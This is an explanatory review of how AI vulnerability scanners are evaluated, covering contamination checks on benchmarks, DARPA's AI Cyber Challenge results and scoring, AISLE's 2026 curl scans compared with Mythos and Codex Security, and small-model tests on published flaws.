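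Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 without the descriptions, which is closer to what a scanner does. It reproduced 3.5% of all the flaws and the same share (5 of 142) of those disclosed after its cutoff. Memory does not seem to have helped, though five successes are too few to be sure.

Models have since become much better at this task. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found that GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tests, or 78.8% when a pass required triggering the intended flaw. It is probably no longer possible to compare such a model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training cutoff, because CyberGym's newest flaws were disclosed in April 2025, most likely before that cutoff.

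A high score on new flaws is more informative than finding no difference between two low scores. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested agents that sort real warnings from false alarms, and reported an F1 of 95.5% on flaws from 10 to 12 months after the model's cutoff. The models could therefore do this job on new material, whatever they remembered from older benchmarks. By contrast, *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) examined the explanations models gave for their verdicts, and found no significant difference in the rate of reasoning errors between CVEs from before and after the training date.

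### Rewriting the code

Comparing a model's results on older and newer flaws cannot keep difficulty constant, because the flaws are different. *RUSTMIZAN* (2026) avoids this problem by testing models on the same flaw in both original and rewritten code. The benchmark contains 42 memory-safety CVEs in Rust programs, packaged as 173 pieces of code that compile. Its software can rename variables and functions, rewrite loops and change the formatting without changing what the code does. A model that recognises the original text should do worse on the rewritten version, while one that analyses the code should do about equally well on both.

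The researchers asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4, to identify the vulnerable lines. Neutral rewriting lowered the average F1 by only 0.5 points, from 21.0, and the researchers saw no overall sign of contamination in this. However, three models lost between 1.1 and 3.5 points, and Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 5. These changes could be noise or a small effect of memorization.

To check that rewriting can expose contamination, the researchers deliberately contaminated three other models by fine-tuning them on the original benchmark. This raised the models' F1 for identifying vulnerable lines by 47 to 72 points. Neutral rewriting removed most or all of this gain, as did a second kind that added misleading comments and names. Scores fell by 44 to 77 points across the two kinds. The misleading version is weaker evidence about memorization, because it also took 5.6 points off the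 average score of the four models that had not been fine-tuned.

*BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues, 2026) also found that overlap between training and test data inflated scores, and that the gain disappeared on records that did not overlap.

Rewriting the code works well against a model that has memorised it. It may work less well against a model that remembers from an advisory that a certain library fails to check a certain length, because the check is still missing after every variable is renamed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro named a CVE and referred to specific line numbers from memory, although its prompt contained no advisory. This did not show in the average scores, and the researchers found it by reading a small sample of the transcripts.

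### Checking whether the training data contained the fix

BenchChecker looks for evidence that a model's training data contained the fix for a particular bug. Developers rarely publish their training data, so the method relies on the model's answers and the public history of the code.

It begins by testing whether the model was trained on the repository. Wu and colleagues choose names that appear repeatedly in that repository, are rare elsewhere and are hard to guess from the surrounding code. They show the model the code leading up to each name and count how often it supplies the right one. Suppose a model that had never seen the repository would succeed with probability P₀ on each of n independent attempts. The probability of at least k successes is then:

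p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

If P₀ = 0.1, for example, six or more successes in 20 attempts would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the model had seen the repository.

BenchChecker then examines the repository as it stood at the model's cutoff and counts the benchmark task as contaminated if the fix was still in the code. Wu and colleagues tested it on three models with known training data. Its AUC was around 0.9 on most of the benchmarks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

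Wu and colleagues have studied the effect of contamination on bug repair, but not on vulnerability scanning. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks, removing the contaminated tasks reduced success rates by 42.5% in 2023 but only 5.2% in 2025. They conclude that newer models depend less on memory.

Some of the reduction occurs because the remaining tasks are harder on average. One system using Claude 4 Sonnet solved 76.8% of all the tasks and 70.1% of the 174 that BenchChecker left in. The share of tasks rated at one to four hours of work rose from 8% to 14%. Restoring the original mix of difficulty gives a success rate of 73.9%, so more than half of the drop comes from the harder mix.

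A model may also be unable to use a fix that was in its training data. In 30 cases, the ten best systems all failed to repair a bug whose fix had probably been in that data. The most common reason, in 16 of the 30, was that they looked for the bug in the wrong place. A scanner also has to find the right place, so having the fix in its training data will not necessarily raise its score.

### Why the results disagree

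These studies use "contamination" for very different amounts of exposure. RustMizan's fine-tuned models were trained on the same programs they were tested on, and their scores rose enormously. In the date comparisons, a flaw counts as exposed if its CVE was public before the cutoff, whether it was covered in hundreds of articles or mentioned in a single line of a change log. If models memorize only the widely covered flaws, the average effect will be small.

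The effect of memory is also harder to detect when models score poorly. Dozono's five models found two thirds of the public flaws, so their scores had plenty of room to fall. CWE-Trace's models scored close to chance, and those in CyberGym's date comparison failed at least 87% of the time, so memory would have had to help a lot to make a visible difference.

Differences in difficulty may also have exaggerated the effect of contamination in the Teamscale comparison and hidden it in JavaVulBench. Deliberate contamination can raise a score by well over 20 points. None of these studies shows that ordinary training does so for vulnerability detection, but most could not have detected a moderate effect.

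### What a date after the cutoff rules out

Testing a model on flaws that became public after its training data ends rules out the most direct ways it could have seen the answers, but testers often have only approximate dates. Dozono and colleagues note that a flaw's fix and details are usually public before its CVE record. The model may therefore have seen the fix for a flaw whose CVE is dated just after the cutoff, so the date of the flaw's first public trace is a safer guide than the CVE date.

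The training cutoff can be uncertain too. Zibaeirad and Vieira had to infer Qwen3's and placed it between late 2024 and early 2025. Their "leakage-free" samples begin in 2025, so the earliest may predate the cutoff. When a developer hasn't published a cutoff, Wu and colleagues assume it fell three months before the model's release.

Even with accurate dates, the model may have been trained on the vulnerable code, which is often much older than the report about it. That could make the flaw easier to spot than one in unfamiliar code. Dozono and colleagues add that AI assistants now write some new code, which may make it resemble what models have already learned. A late report date also offers no protection if the agent can search the web during the test.

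To compare several scanners fairly, testers need flaws that became public after the latest training cutoff among the models involved. Few flaws may qualify, and each new model reduces the number further. Testers can instead create flaws that no model has seen, as the organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did by planting them in real software.

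## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: planting flaws that no model has seen

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition between automated systems that find and repair security flaws. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran it with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. The final's scored round opened on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours, during which no team could help its system. The organisers inserted new flaws into real open-source projects, including curl. Andrew Carney, who managed the programme, said in DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025) that these flaws had "never been seen by any person or LLM before".

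### The tasks and the rules

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final. Organisers and members of several teams wrote it, under the supervision of the winning team's leader. They count 48 scored tasks drawn from 24 projects of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. In 16 tasks, a system had to search a whole project, and in the other 32 it had to find flaws that a proposed change to a project introduced or exposed. The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. Eight of the proposed changes contained no planted flaw and tested only whether a system would find real ones.

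Every team had $85,000 for cloud computing, $50,000 for commercial language models, six hours for each change and twelve for each whole project, according to *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), no team learned in advance which projects would appear. The systems could go online only to reach the competition's servers, approved models and the material needed to build and run the code.

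To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to prove it by submitting an input that made the program crash when the organisers ran it. Each task came with small test programs that fed inputs into the project. (The rules call these harnesses, but they are unrelated to the harness around a model.) Real flaws that nobody had planted also scored if a system could prove them, so a correct finding did not count as a false alarm just because the organisers had not known about it.

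A flaw that causes no crash could not score under this standard, though special detectors can turn several kinds of misbehaviour into a crash, including some file-access and command-injection flaws in Java. Some flaws that did score would count as bugs rather than vulnerabilities under stricter rules on crashes, such as curl's.

### What the systems found

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA describes the patching rate as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but 43 is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws, which gave a discovery rate of 77%. A later review reduced the total to 63, which raised the rate to 86% without any new discoveries.

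The 86% also combines the results of different systems. No single system proved more than 43 flaws, so none had a recall above 68% on the planted flaws.

In August 2025, DARPA reported that the teams had also found 18 real flaws and patched 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, with 12 of the flaws patched. These finds are good evidence that the systems could detect flaws the organisers hadn't planted. As with other live code, they can't be used to calculate recall because the total number of flaws is unknown.

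At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%), according to Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. These rates are not directly comparable with the final's 86% and 68%, because the semifinal used five projects and different flaws, and a system had to prove a flaw before earning credit for a patch. The final dropped that requirement because it had disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but weak at discovery. The systems probably did improve a great deal with another year of work and newer models, but part of the increase may come from the new tasks and rules.

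DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per task and compared it with the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But Carney's slides define the $152 as the cost of one successful submission, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's report, or a correct grouping of these. One flaw could lead to several successful submissions.

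The figure of $152 per success probably includes duplicates. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at that rate would pay for about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues' submission counts, which exclude duplicates, total only 590, even with wrong submissions included. One team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. The winner's spending is a better guide to the cost of a flaw. That team spent $103,300, including the cost of patching, or about $2,400 for each of the 43 flaws it proved.

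### What the ranking measured

DARPA wanted systems that repair software, so it gave more points for patches than for discoveries. The score for each task was:

Score = A × (discovery + patches + report assessments + bundles)

A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, and the value of each fell steadily to half by the deadline. A bundle is a claim that certain submissions concern the same flaw. A bundle that correctly paired a proof with its patch earned an extra half of their combined value, and an incorrect one lost as many points as a correct one would have earned. A system that immediately found, patched and paired a flaw could therefore earn 12 points, only 2 of them for the discovery.

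The multiplier A penalised inaccurate submissions:

A = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of a system's counted submissions that were correct. The penalty was negligible at r = 0.9, about 6% at r = 0.5, and about 13% at r = 0.4. Duplicate proofs had no effect on r, but surplus patches lowered it.

The table below combines the number of vulnerabilities each system proved, from Kim and colleagues, with the scores and spending from Zhang and colleagues.

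| Team | Vulnerabilities proved | Discovery points | Patch points | Final score | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 34 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 | $57,800 |
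| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 | $7,800 |

The final ranking is a misleading guide to which system was the best scanner. 42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many flaws as the winner but came sixth, mainly because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission software. Theori proved six more flaws than Trail of Bits but finished behind it. Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and would have come second without the accuracy penalties.

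Some systems also broke down. One task used the network analyser Wireshark, whose compiled test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space. Trail of Bits and Theori scored little after that stage of the contest, and Zhang and colleagues think full disks are the most likely cause. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Such failures matter to anyone who wants to leave a scanner running unattended, but they are weak evidence of how well a system finds flaws when it works. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a lack of ability from an outage or a poor choice of strategy in the records.

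The teams had equal budgets but spent different amounts. Team Atlanta spent more than three times as much as Theori, which earned the most points per dollar, and no team used up either of its allowances. The contest therefore compared what each team could do with the same resources available, including how well it used them. It did not show how many flaws each system would find for the same money. The teams also chose different models, so the results can't be used to rank models.

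### Tuning a system to the contest

The security firm Trail of Bits, which later came second in the competition, objected to two parts of DARPA's first published plans. In *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), the firm pointed out that the sample task put a flaw disclosed in 2021 back into the Linux kernel. Commercial models had almost certainly been trained on text about such flaws, so a system that relied on those models might score well and then struggle outside the competition. The firm also expected teams to know the projects in advance and tailor their systems to them, so it recommended keeping at least 65% of the projects secret.

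For the final, DARPA kept all of them secret, and most of the planted flaws were new and written by hand. The scoring guide also banned models that work as lookup tables matching projects to flaws, and attempts to exploit the scoring formula without addressing vulnerabilities.

The teams could still prepare. All the projects came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, and five teams had collected test inputs from public sources like this one before the contest. The teams also had three unscored practice rounds under similar conditions. This was fair, but a system prepared this way might do less well on a company's private code, where no such inputs exist.

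The scoring also influenced what the teams built. Team Atlanta's system could write patches for flaws it had not proved were real, but the team decided after long debate not to submit any. Theori did submit such patches, and three were correct. A different penalty for errors could have led both teams to choose differently. Carney said the scoreboard accurately reflected performance in the competition, but not the teams' "potential or even capability today".

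### How much did the language models add?

Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzing on the flaws planted for the final. Fuzzing doesn't draw on training data, so the results help show how hard the flaws were to find without any memory of them. Dozono and colleagues had no such control for their flaws.

Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter rules. The organisers had deliberately made some of the C flaws easy to trigger, to test patching and the recognition of duplicates. The 86% discovery rate therefore does not measure the share of difficult flaws that AI can find.

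The competitors found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing had missed (8 of 10 in C and 14 of 19 in Java). Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to language models. Three teams had added little except a language model to basic fuzzing, and each found several of these flaws. The models could, for example, work out the file format a program expected and write a valid file that triggered the flaw. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running the same systems without their models. Longer fuzzing might also have found some of these flaws.

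Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks where the system received the proposed change, which indicated roughly where to look. Such tasks are realistic, since developers review changes every day. But they are much easier than scanning a whole project, so the result should not be applied to a scan of curl or Firefox.

Patch figures need a similar check. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI tools a working proof of each flaw and asked them to fix the flaw. Of the patches that passed every automatic test, experts rejected 38% from one tool and 46% from the other. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. DARPA's rules provided for human review after the round, and without it the contest would have rewarded some of these repairs.

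### The surrounding code is still familiar

A model's training data can include a project's original code, even though it cannot include a newly written flaw. A model trained on many copies of curl's public code may flag an inserted function simply because it does not fit with the rest. The scoring guide prohibited teams from comparing the task with the public version of a project, or from using signs of authorship to identify the organisers' changes. These rules cover what a team builds into its system but cannot remove what a model learned in training, and no published test shows how much prior exposure to the original code helped.

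Planted flaws also stop being new once the organisers publish them. DARPA has been releasing the tasks for others to study, so the training data of newer models may include the answers. The 2025 results remain valid for the systems that took part, but a newer model's score on the same tasks would need to be checked for contamination, as with any public benchmark.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

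Researchers who test fuzzers had faced this question for years. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues pointed out in *LAVA* (2016) that measuring misses and false alarms requires programs with known flaws. Their software, also called LAVA, automatically makes small edits to a program's source code and can add thousands of flaws. In early experiments, many popular tools found only about 2% of the added flaws, according to NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder*.

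Modern fuzzers commonly find LAVA's flaws, while natural ones in real programs remain undiscovered. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found that simple techniques were enough to expose LAVA's flaws, such as giving the fuzzer a dictionary of values to try, or splitting a comparison with a long value into several short ones so that the fuzzer can guess the value piece by piece. LAVA also tended to put its flaws on a program's main path, where a fuzzer is likely to go. Later versions planted flaws that were harder to find but still differed significantly from natural ones. A high score on LAVA could therefore mean only that a tool was good at finding LAVA's flaws.

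The Magma benchmark, first described in *Magma* (2020), uses real flaws instead. Its developers restore old flaws in recent versions of programs by undoing the fixes. For each flaw, they also add a small check that records whether the fuzzer reached the faulty code and whether it triggered the flaw. The first version had 118 flaws of 11 kinds in seven programs. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) notes that LAVA-M, a widely used set of LAVA flaws, had far more flaws per program, but all of one artificial kind.

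The extra check makes a miss easier to interpret. When Hazimeh and colleagues ran three fuzzers for 24 hours on the current version, they reached 77 of its 127 flaws but triggered only 43. The fuzzers reached the code for the other 34 but did not produce the conditions for a fault. This realism requires upkeep because programs change. By 2025, 57 of the 138 flaws in the previous version no longer fitted the code, and the developers had to repair or retire them.

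Magma's approach of reusing known flaws works for fuzzers because they aren't trained on published advisories. A language model may have been trained on the advisory for every flaw in the set, so there is a trade-off between realism and novelty. DARPA's organisers chose novelty, though they based most of their flaws loosely on past ones.

In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), Stenberg looked at the six flaws planted in curl, his own project. Three were crashes in handlers for invented network protocols, one of them called "totallyfineprotocl". Others were in new code for reading a web server's reply and in a made-up login method. He thought the flaws were "rather straight forward" and that many current tools would find them, although he had seen only part of the code and had hardly looked at the other projects. Zhang and colleagues describe three planted flaws, one of them in curl, as backdoors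 labelled with the word "flag", like those in hacking contests. A programmer would be unlikely to leave such a backdoor in code by accident.

Yet at least two of the six curl flaws were not found by any team. To trigger them, an input had to pass through several steps of encoding or encryption, and the models made errors in those steps. Stenberg was judging how visible the flaws were in the source code, while the contest required a working input. A scanner that only had to point at suspicious code might have reported them. In this respect the final was harder than an ordinary scan, even if the flaws were crude.

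A reader of Stenberg's post suggested that the organisers had avoided old CVEs because models might remember them. Stenberg agreed this was reasonable, but would have preferred flaws based on a past CVE and altered so that they no longer matched it. ZeroDayBench, a benchmark from 2026, also starts from known flaws and moves them into other codebases. A model then can't locate the flaw by remembering the original advisory, which describes a different program, but it may still recognise the mistake.

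## AISLE on curl after two empty scans, August 2026

Software in current use also contains flaws that no model's training data describes, and testers don't have to plant them. In August 2026 AISLE, which sells an AI vulnerability scanner, ran it on curl just after Stenberg reported that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security were finding nothing more there. AISLE's reports led to six CVEs, and the company announced the result as "six to zero".

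### From three pending CVEs to ten

curl's maintainers had accepted no vulnerability reports in July, to give themselves a rest, as Stenberg explains in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). They feared a flood when they reopened on 3 August, but only seven reports came in the first week, according to Stenberg's newsletters, archived as *2026 August*. By the middle of the month, three confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. The project had stopped adding features on 8 August and was issuing release candidates.

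On 24 August Stenberg wrote on Mastodon that three CVEs were still pending. "Mythos says it can't find any more," he added, and "Codex security shows an empty list." ZeroPath had no findings either, though AISLE's headline mentions only Anthropic and OpenAI. AISLE says it ran its own system after this post. That same day, curl received reports of three of the flaws that became CVEs.

On 25 August Stenberg posted the score "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". AISLE reported two more of the eventual CVEs on 26 August and the last on 27 August. By 28 August curl had ten CVEs pending, and AISLE had reported six of the seven new ones.

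curl (2026) published all ten with version 8.22.0 on 2 September. The maintainers rated AISLE's six low, and several affect few users. *CVE-2026-80231* (2026), for example, occurs only on Windows and macOS, and *CVE-2026-82208* (2026) only in copies of curl built with the wolfSSL encryption library.

### The other 23 reports

By AISLE's figures, 28 of the 29 reports described real defects, and curl accepted six of the 29 (21%) as vulnerabilities. AISLE's customer story about curl describes the others as "valid, low-level bugs", apart from one false positive. AISLE says curl's maintainers decided whether each finding was real.

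The maintainers may not have finished judging the August batch. In *Daniel's week* of 5 September, Stenberg wrote that they had paused their assessments a few days before the release and were returning to an "extensive queue", most of it from AISLE. They already knew that some of the queued reports were true vulnerabilities. He did not say whether these vulnerabilities were part of the August batch, but if any were, AISLE's count for August should be higher than six.

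The next release, in October, included 18 more CVEs from AISLE. The company attributes them to an audit that Stenberg requested after the August result. But in its headline, it credits that audit with 24 CVEs, "18 Ship Today", so it may be counting the six from August as part of the same work.

Even the total of 29 is uncertain. Stenberg posted it on 25 August, but AISLE dates three of the six accepted reports to the next two days. curl's *CVE-2026-82209* (2026) confirms one of those dates. Either AISLE had told the maintainers about these flaws before filing formal reports, or the six came from a batch larger than 29.

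AISLE's announcement includes no response from Anthropic or OpenAI. Stenberg linked to it in his newsletter and called the company "our friends at Aisle". He did not object there to the comparison, which he had started himself.

### AISLE's case for a clean comparison

AISLE argues that the comparison was unusually clean because Stenberg had published the baseline before AISLE had a result. This is a real advantage, because someone else had run the rival products and reported the outcome, so AISLE could not have run them carelessly or picked the weakest of several results. Going last should also have made AISLE's task harder, since the earlier scanners had already had a chance to find the easy flaws. ZeroPath, by contrast, had gone first in the comparison it advertised in May.

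AISLE also points out that it searched current production code, so its system could not have memorised benchmark answers. The flaws were unpublished, though published ones could still provide clues. For example, CVE-2026-80231 lets curl reuse an open connection after a trusted-certificate setting has changed. It closely resembles the connection-reuse flaw that Mythos found in May, and any scanner could have followed that clue. The May scan had looked for repeats of curl's older mistakes, so missing this one counts against Mythos.

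Finally, curl's maintainers decided which findings were real and which deserved a CVE. They had no scanner to sell, and accepting a report meant more work for them. Their standard changes over time. Stenberg explained that by November, when Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl, the project was rejecting more of the unlikely ones. Some of AISLE's six might have counted as just bugs by then. A stricter standard could have lowered AISLE's score, but a score of zero would have stayed at zero.

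### Code, effort and instructions

Nobody has named the commits that the scanners searched, but this hardly matters for these six flaws. All six are listed by curl as present in version 8.21.0, released in June, so any scan of all of curl that summer covered code containing them. Some are much older, such as *CVE-2026-80230* (2026), which had been in curl since version 7.45.0, and CVE-2026-82209, which had been there since 7.46.0.

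A bigger gap is the amount of searching, because nobody has published the money spent, the number of runs or the time taken for any of the scanners. Stenberg's phrase "any more" suggests that Mythos had searched curl repeatedly. The empty list in Codex Security could mean that a fresh scan had found nothing, or only that the maintainers had dealt with everything that had been on it. AISLE says it analysed the full codebase, but its reports arrived over four days and could have come from one run or several.

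The prompts are unpublished too, and they could have affected the score directly. The May scan with Mythos had to discard any finding in code that a normal build of curl leaves out. If the August scan followed the same rule, it might have discarded the wolfSSL flaw even if the model had found it. Testers can also set a scanner to report only near-certain findings. Most of AISLE's reports turned out not to be vulnerabilities, at least at first, so its threshold was not especially strict. Mythos may have had a stricter one.

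### Human help and AISLE's history with curl

AISLE calls its system autonomous, but Stenberg writes in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) that several AISLE engineers had spent "a lot of time and energy" pointing the tool at curl, and that "a team of skilled humans" backed up its findings. He was describing about a year of cooperation, so his remarks do not show how much the engineers did in August, but they make it unsafe to assume that software alone chose and checked the 29 reports. AISLE's specialists were also running their own product, while Stenberg appears to have used the other tools as a customer.

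By then AISLE already had eleven CVEs in curl, and curl had been using its scanner since February 2026. Stenberg praised AISLE's engineers as "very good at listening in and adjusting for our needs and wants" in a testimonial the company published in September. Such experience helps a company learn which reports curl's maintainers will accept.

AISLE's earlier work also made the August search harder, because the maintainers had already fixed the flaws it had found. AISLE's earlier scans had missed flaws such as CVE-2026-80230, as had the other scanners. AISLE says it constantly improves its system and made important improvements in late summer. The August reports may therefore be due to a better scanner, more searching, or luck. A fair test would have included AISLE's previous version as another baseline.

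### Would anyone have heard about a third empty scan?

AISLE did not announce beforehand that it would scan curl or how it would count the result. If AISLE, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had found no curl CVEs, it would have had little reason to publish a post about it. Its post ends by offering readers a paid audit of their own code.

Stenberg's openness reduces this problem somewhat. He had just told his followers about the empty scans by Mythos and Codex Security, and he might well have reported one by AISLE. But he could only report scans he knew about. Other companies may have read his post on 24 August, searched curl, found nothing and kept quiet. If so, AISLE's six flaws would still be real, but the published comparison would be the most striking of several, and a repeat would probably be less one-sided.

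### Why six to zero is not a ranking

The order of the scans can produce such a score by itself. Suppose two equally good scanners, A and B, can each find 20 flaws that the other misses. If the maintainers run A first and fix what it reports until it finds nothing more, B then wins 20 to zero. If B had gone first, A would have won by the same score.

The August case is less extreme, because curl had already used AISLE too. But when maintainers have fixed a scanner's earlier findings, a score of zero shows only that the scanner has nothing to add, not how good it is. AISLE's customer story makes a worse comparison, between the single CVE from Mythos's spring scan and 17 that AISLE had collected over about a year.

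Results from the following month also complicate the ranking. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw found with the company's new OSS Scanner. curl's maintainers rated its severity high, only the third such rating since 2021. The flaw could let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it, though the maintainers consider the necessary conditions very hard to meet. Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) calls it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time.

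The maintainers brought the next release forward because of this flaw, so it must have been in a version people were already using. The September release had received no new features since early August. The flaw was therefore very probably in the code that AISLE and Mythos searched, and neither reported it. By mid-September, Anthropic's tools had found one high-severity flaw that AISLE's August run had missed, and AISLE had found six low-severity flaws that Mythos had missed.

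AISLE presents the August result as support for its thesis that the system around a model matters more than the model. It has also defended this thesis with a test of small models. The August result cannot separate the effect of the system from that of the model, because Codex Security is also a system built around a model and AISLE did not name the models it used on curl. Testing the thesis would require running the same model in both systems, or different models in the same one.

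AISLE also quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux. He replied to Stenberg's score that he was seeing the same for Linux, and added, "No idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow". His comment is valuable because he handles a great many reports and does not work for AISLE, and it makes it less likely that AISLE's success was limited to curl. But he gave no counts and did not say which other scanners had searched the same Linux code, or for how long. "The same" could mean that other scanners had found nothing, or just that AISLE was sending many good reports.

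### What an empty scan means

The August case does establish that a program can still contain vulnerabilities after several leading scanners have found none. A simple model shows why this should not be surprising. Suppose n flaws remain and a scanner has the same chance q of finding each one, independently of the others. The probability of an empty scan is then:

P(empty) = (1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance of finding each flaw | 6 flaws left | 20 flaws left | 50 flaws left |
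|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 74% | 36% | 8% |
| 20% | 26% | 1% | Almost 0% |

If a scanner has a 20% chance of finding each flaw, an empty result is good evidence that fewer than 20 remain, but if the chance is 1%, it is weak evidence against even 50. Mythos's recall on curl in May was at most about 6%. At that rate, a single scan would miss all six of the flaws AISLE found about 70% of the time.

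The August scan may have been better than the May one, with a newer model or more searching. But flaws that survive repeated scans tend to be those the scanner is bad at finding. As maintainers fix the others, the scanner becomes less likely to find any given flaw that remains, so another run may add little. An empty result from a second scanner is more informative, but only if the two tend to miss different flaws.

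An empty scan still gives a maintainer a reason to stop running that scanner with the same instructions for a while and to try another scanner or a different approach. If the scanner has found most of the known flaws in similar code, an empty result also suggests that few flaws of the same kinds remain. For curl in August there was no such measurement, and many more flaws followed. The October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities. Ten days later, in *Daniel's week* of 24 October, Stenberg wrote that thirteen more were confirmed and that he had been receiving about ten new reports a day.

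## AISLE's test of small models on Mythos's published finds

AISLE has argued since April 2026 that the system matters more than the model. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos and presented some of the flaws the model had found, including a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Within two days AISLE had shown the affected pieces of code to small, cheap models, which "recovered much of the same analysis", according to *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist.

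### One function at a time

For the FreeBSD flaw, AISLE extracted just the vulnerable function and asked eight models to assess it for vulnerabilities. In the prompt, AISLE explained that the function handles credentials arriving over the network and that a certain length value comes from the incoming message. Each model got a single request and no tools.

All eight models found that the function copies data into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fits. Seven rated the flaw critical and one rated it high. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

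The OpenBSD flaw is subtler and involves the numbers that track data in a connection getting so large that they wrap around. AISLE graded the eight answers. GPT-OSS-120b got an A+ and was the only model to recover the whole chain of reasoning that Anthropic had published. Kimi K2 got an A-, and the other six ranged from B+ down to an F for Qwen3 32B, which had called the code robust.

Fort concludes that ability in this field is "jagged", meaning that a model can do well on one security task and badly on another. That may be true, but one answer per model on the OpenBSD flaw is weak evidence for it, because the same model can answer differently if asked again.

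He also reports "something close to inverse scaling" on a third task, a harmless piece of Java that looks vulnerable. The full results don't really support this. GPT-OSS-20b answered correctly, but most of the other small models failed, including Codestral, Gemma 4 31B and the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek R1, one of the open models that succeeded, is a large model with 671 billion parameters.

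### A needle and two pieces of straw

Mythos had started from whole codebases. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* contrasted finding a needle in a haystack with finding a "needle with two pieces of straw". Giving a model one function shows it where to look and suggests that there is something to find.

Fort acknowledges that the prompts also often included hints such as "consider wraparound behavior", which points directly to the difficult part of the OpenBSD flaw. He calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

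Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection. Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, gave five models the same two flaws without AISLE's hints. Each model had eight attempts with the whole file and eight with only the flawed function. For the FreeBSD flaw, four of the models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus) made the flaw their main finding and explained part of how it works in 2 of 32 attempts with the whole file and 22 of 32 with only the function. Semgrep's FreeBSD figures for the fifth model, DeepSeek R1, contradict each other.

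Semgrep's summary says that no model correctly found the FreeBSD flaw in the whole file. That is a strict reading, because Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of its eight attempts, though only after reporting something else. A maintainer who read those answers to the end would have been led to the flaw.

The OpenBSD results give some idea of how much the hint helped. Shown only the function, most of Semgrep's models noticed a missing check and the crash it could cause. But 36 of the 40 attempts missed the part of the explanation that Semgrep labels "w", presumably the wraparound, which AISLE's prompt had supplied. Even with the hint, DeepSeek R1 considered the wraparound in AISLE's test and dismissed it.

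Fort replies that narrowing the search is the harness's job. He argues that a well-designed harness will end up giving the model small pieces of code with useful context, and Anthropic's own harness ranks files by how likely they are to contain bugs. Semgrep's figures partly support him, because the same models did far better when given less code. But in both tests, people who already knew the answer picked the function. Without that knowledge, a harness must also send the model thousands of harmless functions, and the method is only practical if the model can dismiss most of them.

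### The same function after the repair

After Fort's post appeared, Chase Brower pointed out on X that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort called this "a very fair test" and ran it on AISLE's models. Six of them completed three runs on each version of the function. The table shows how often each model called the code vulnerable and its grade on the OpenBSD flaw. The last row shows a hypothetical scanner that gives the same answer for any code.

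| Model | Flawed function | Repaired function | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | F |
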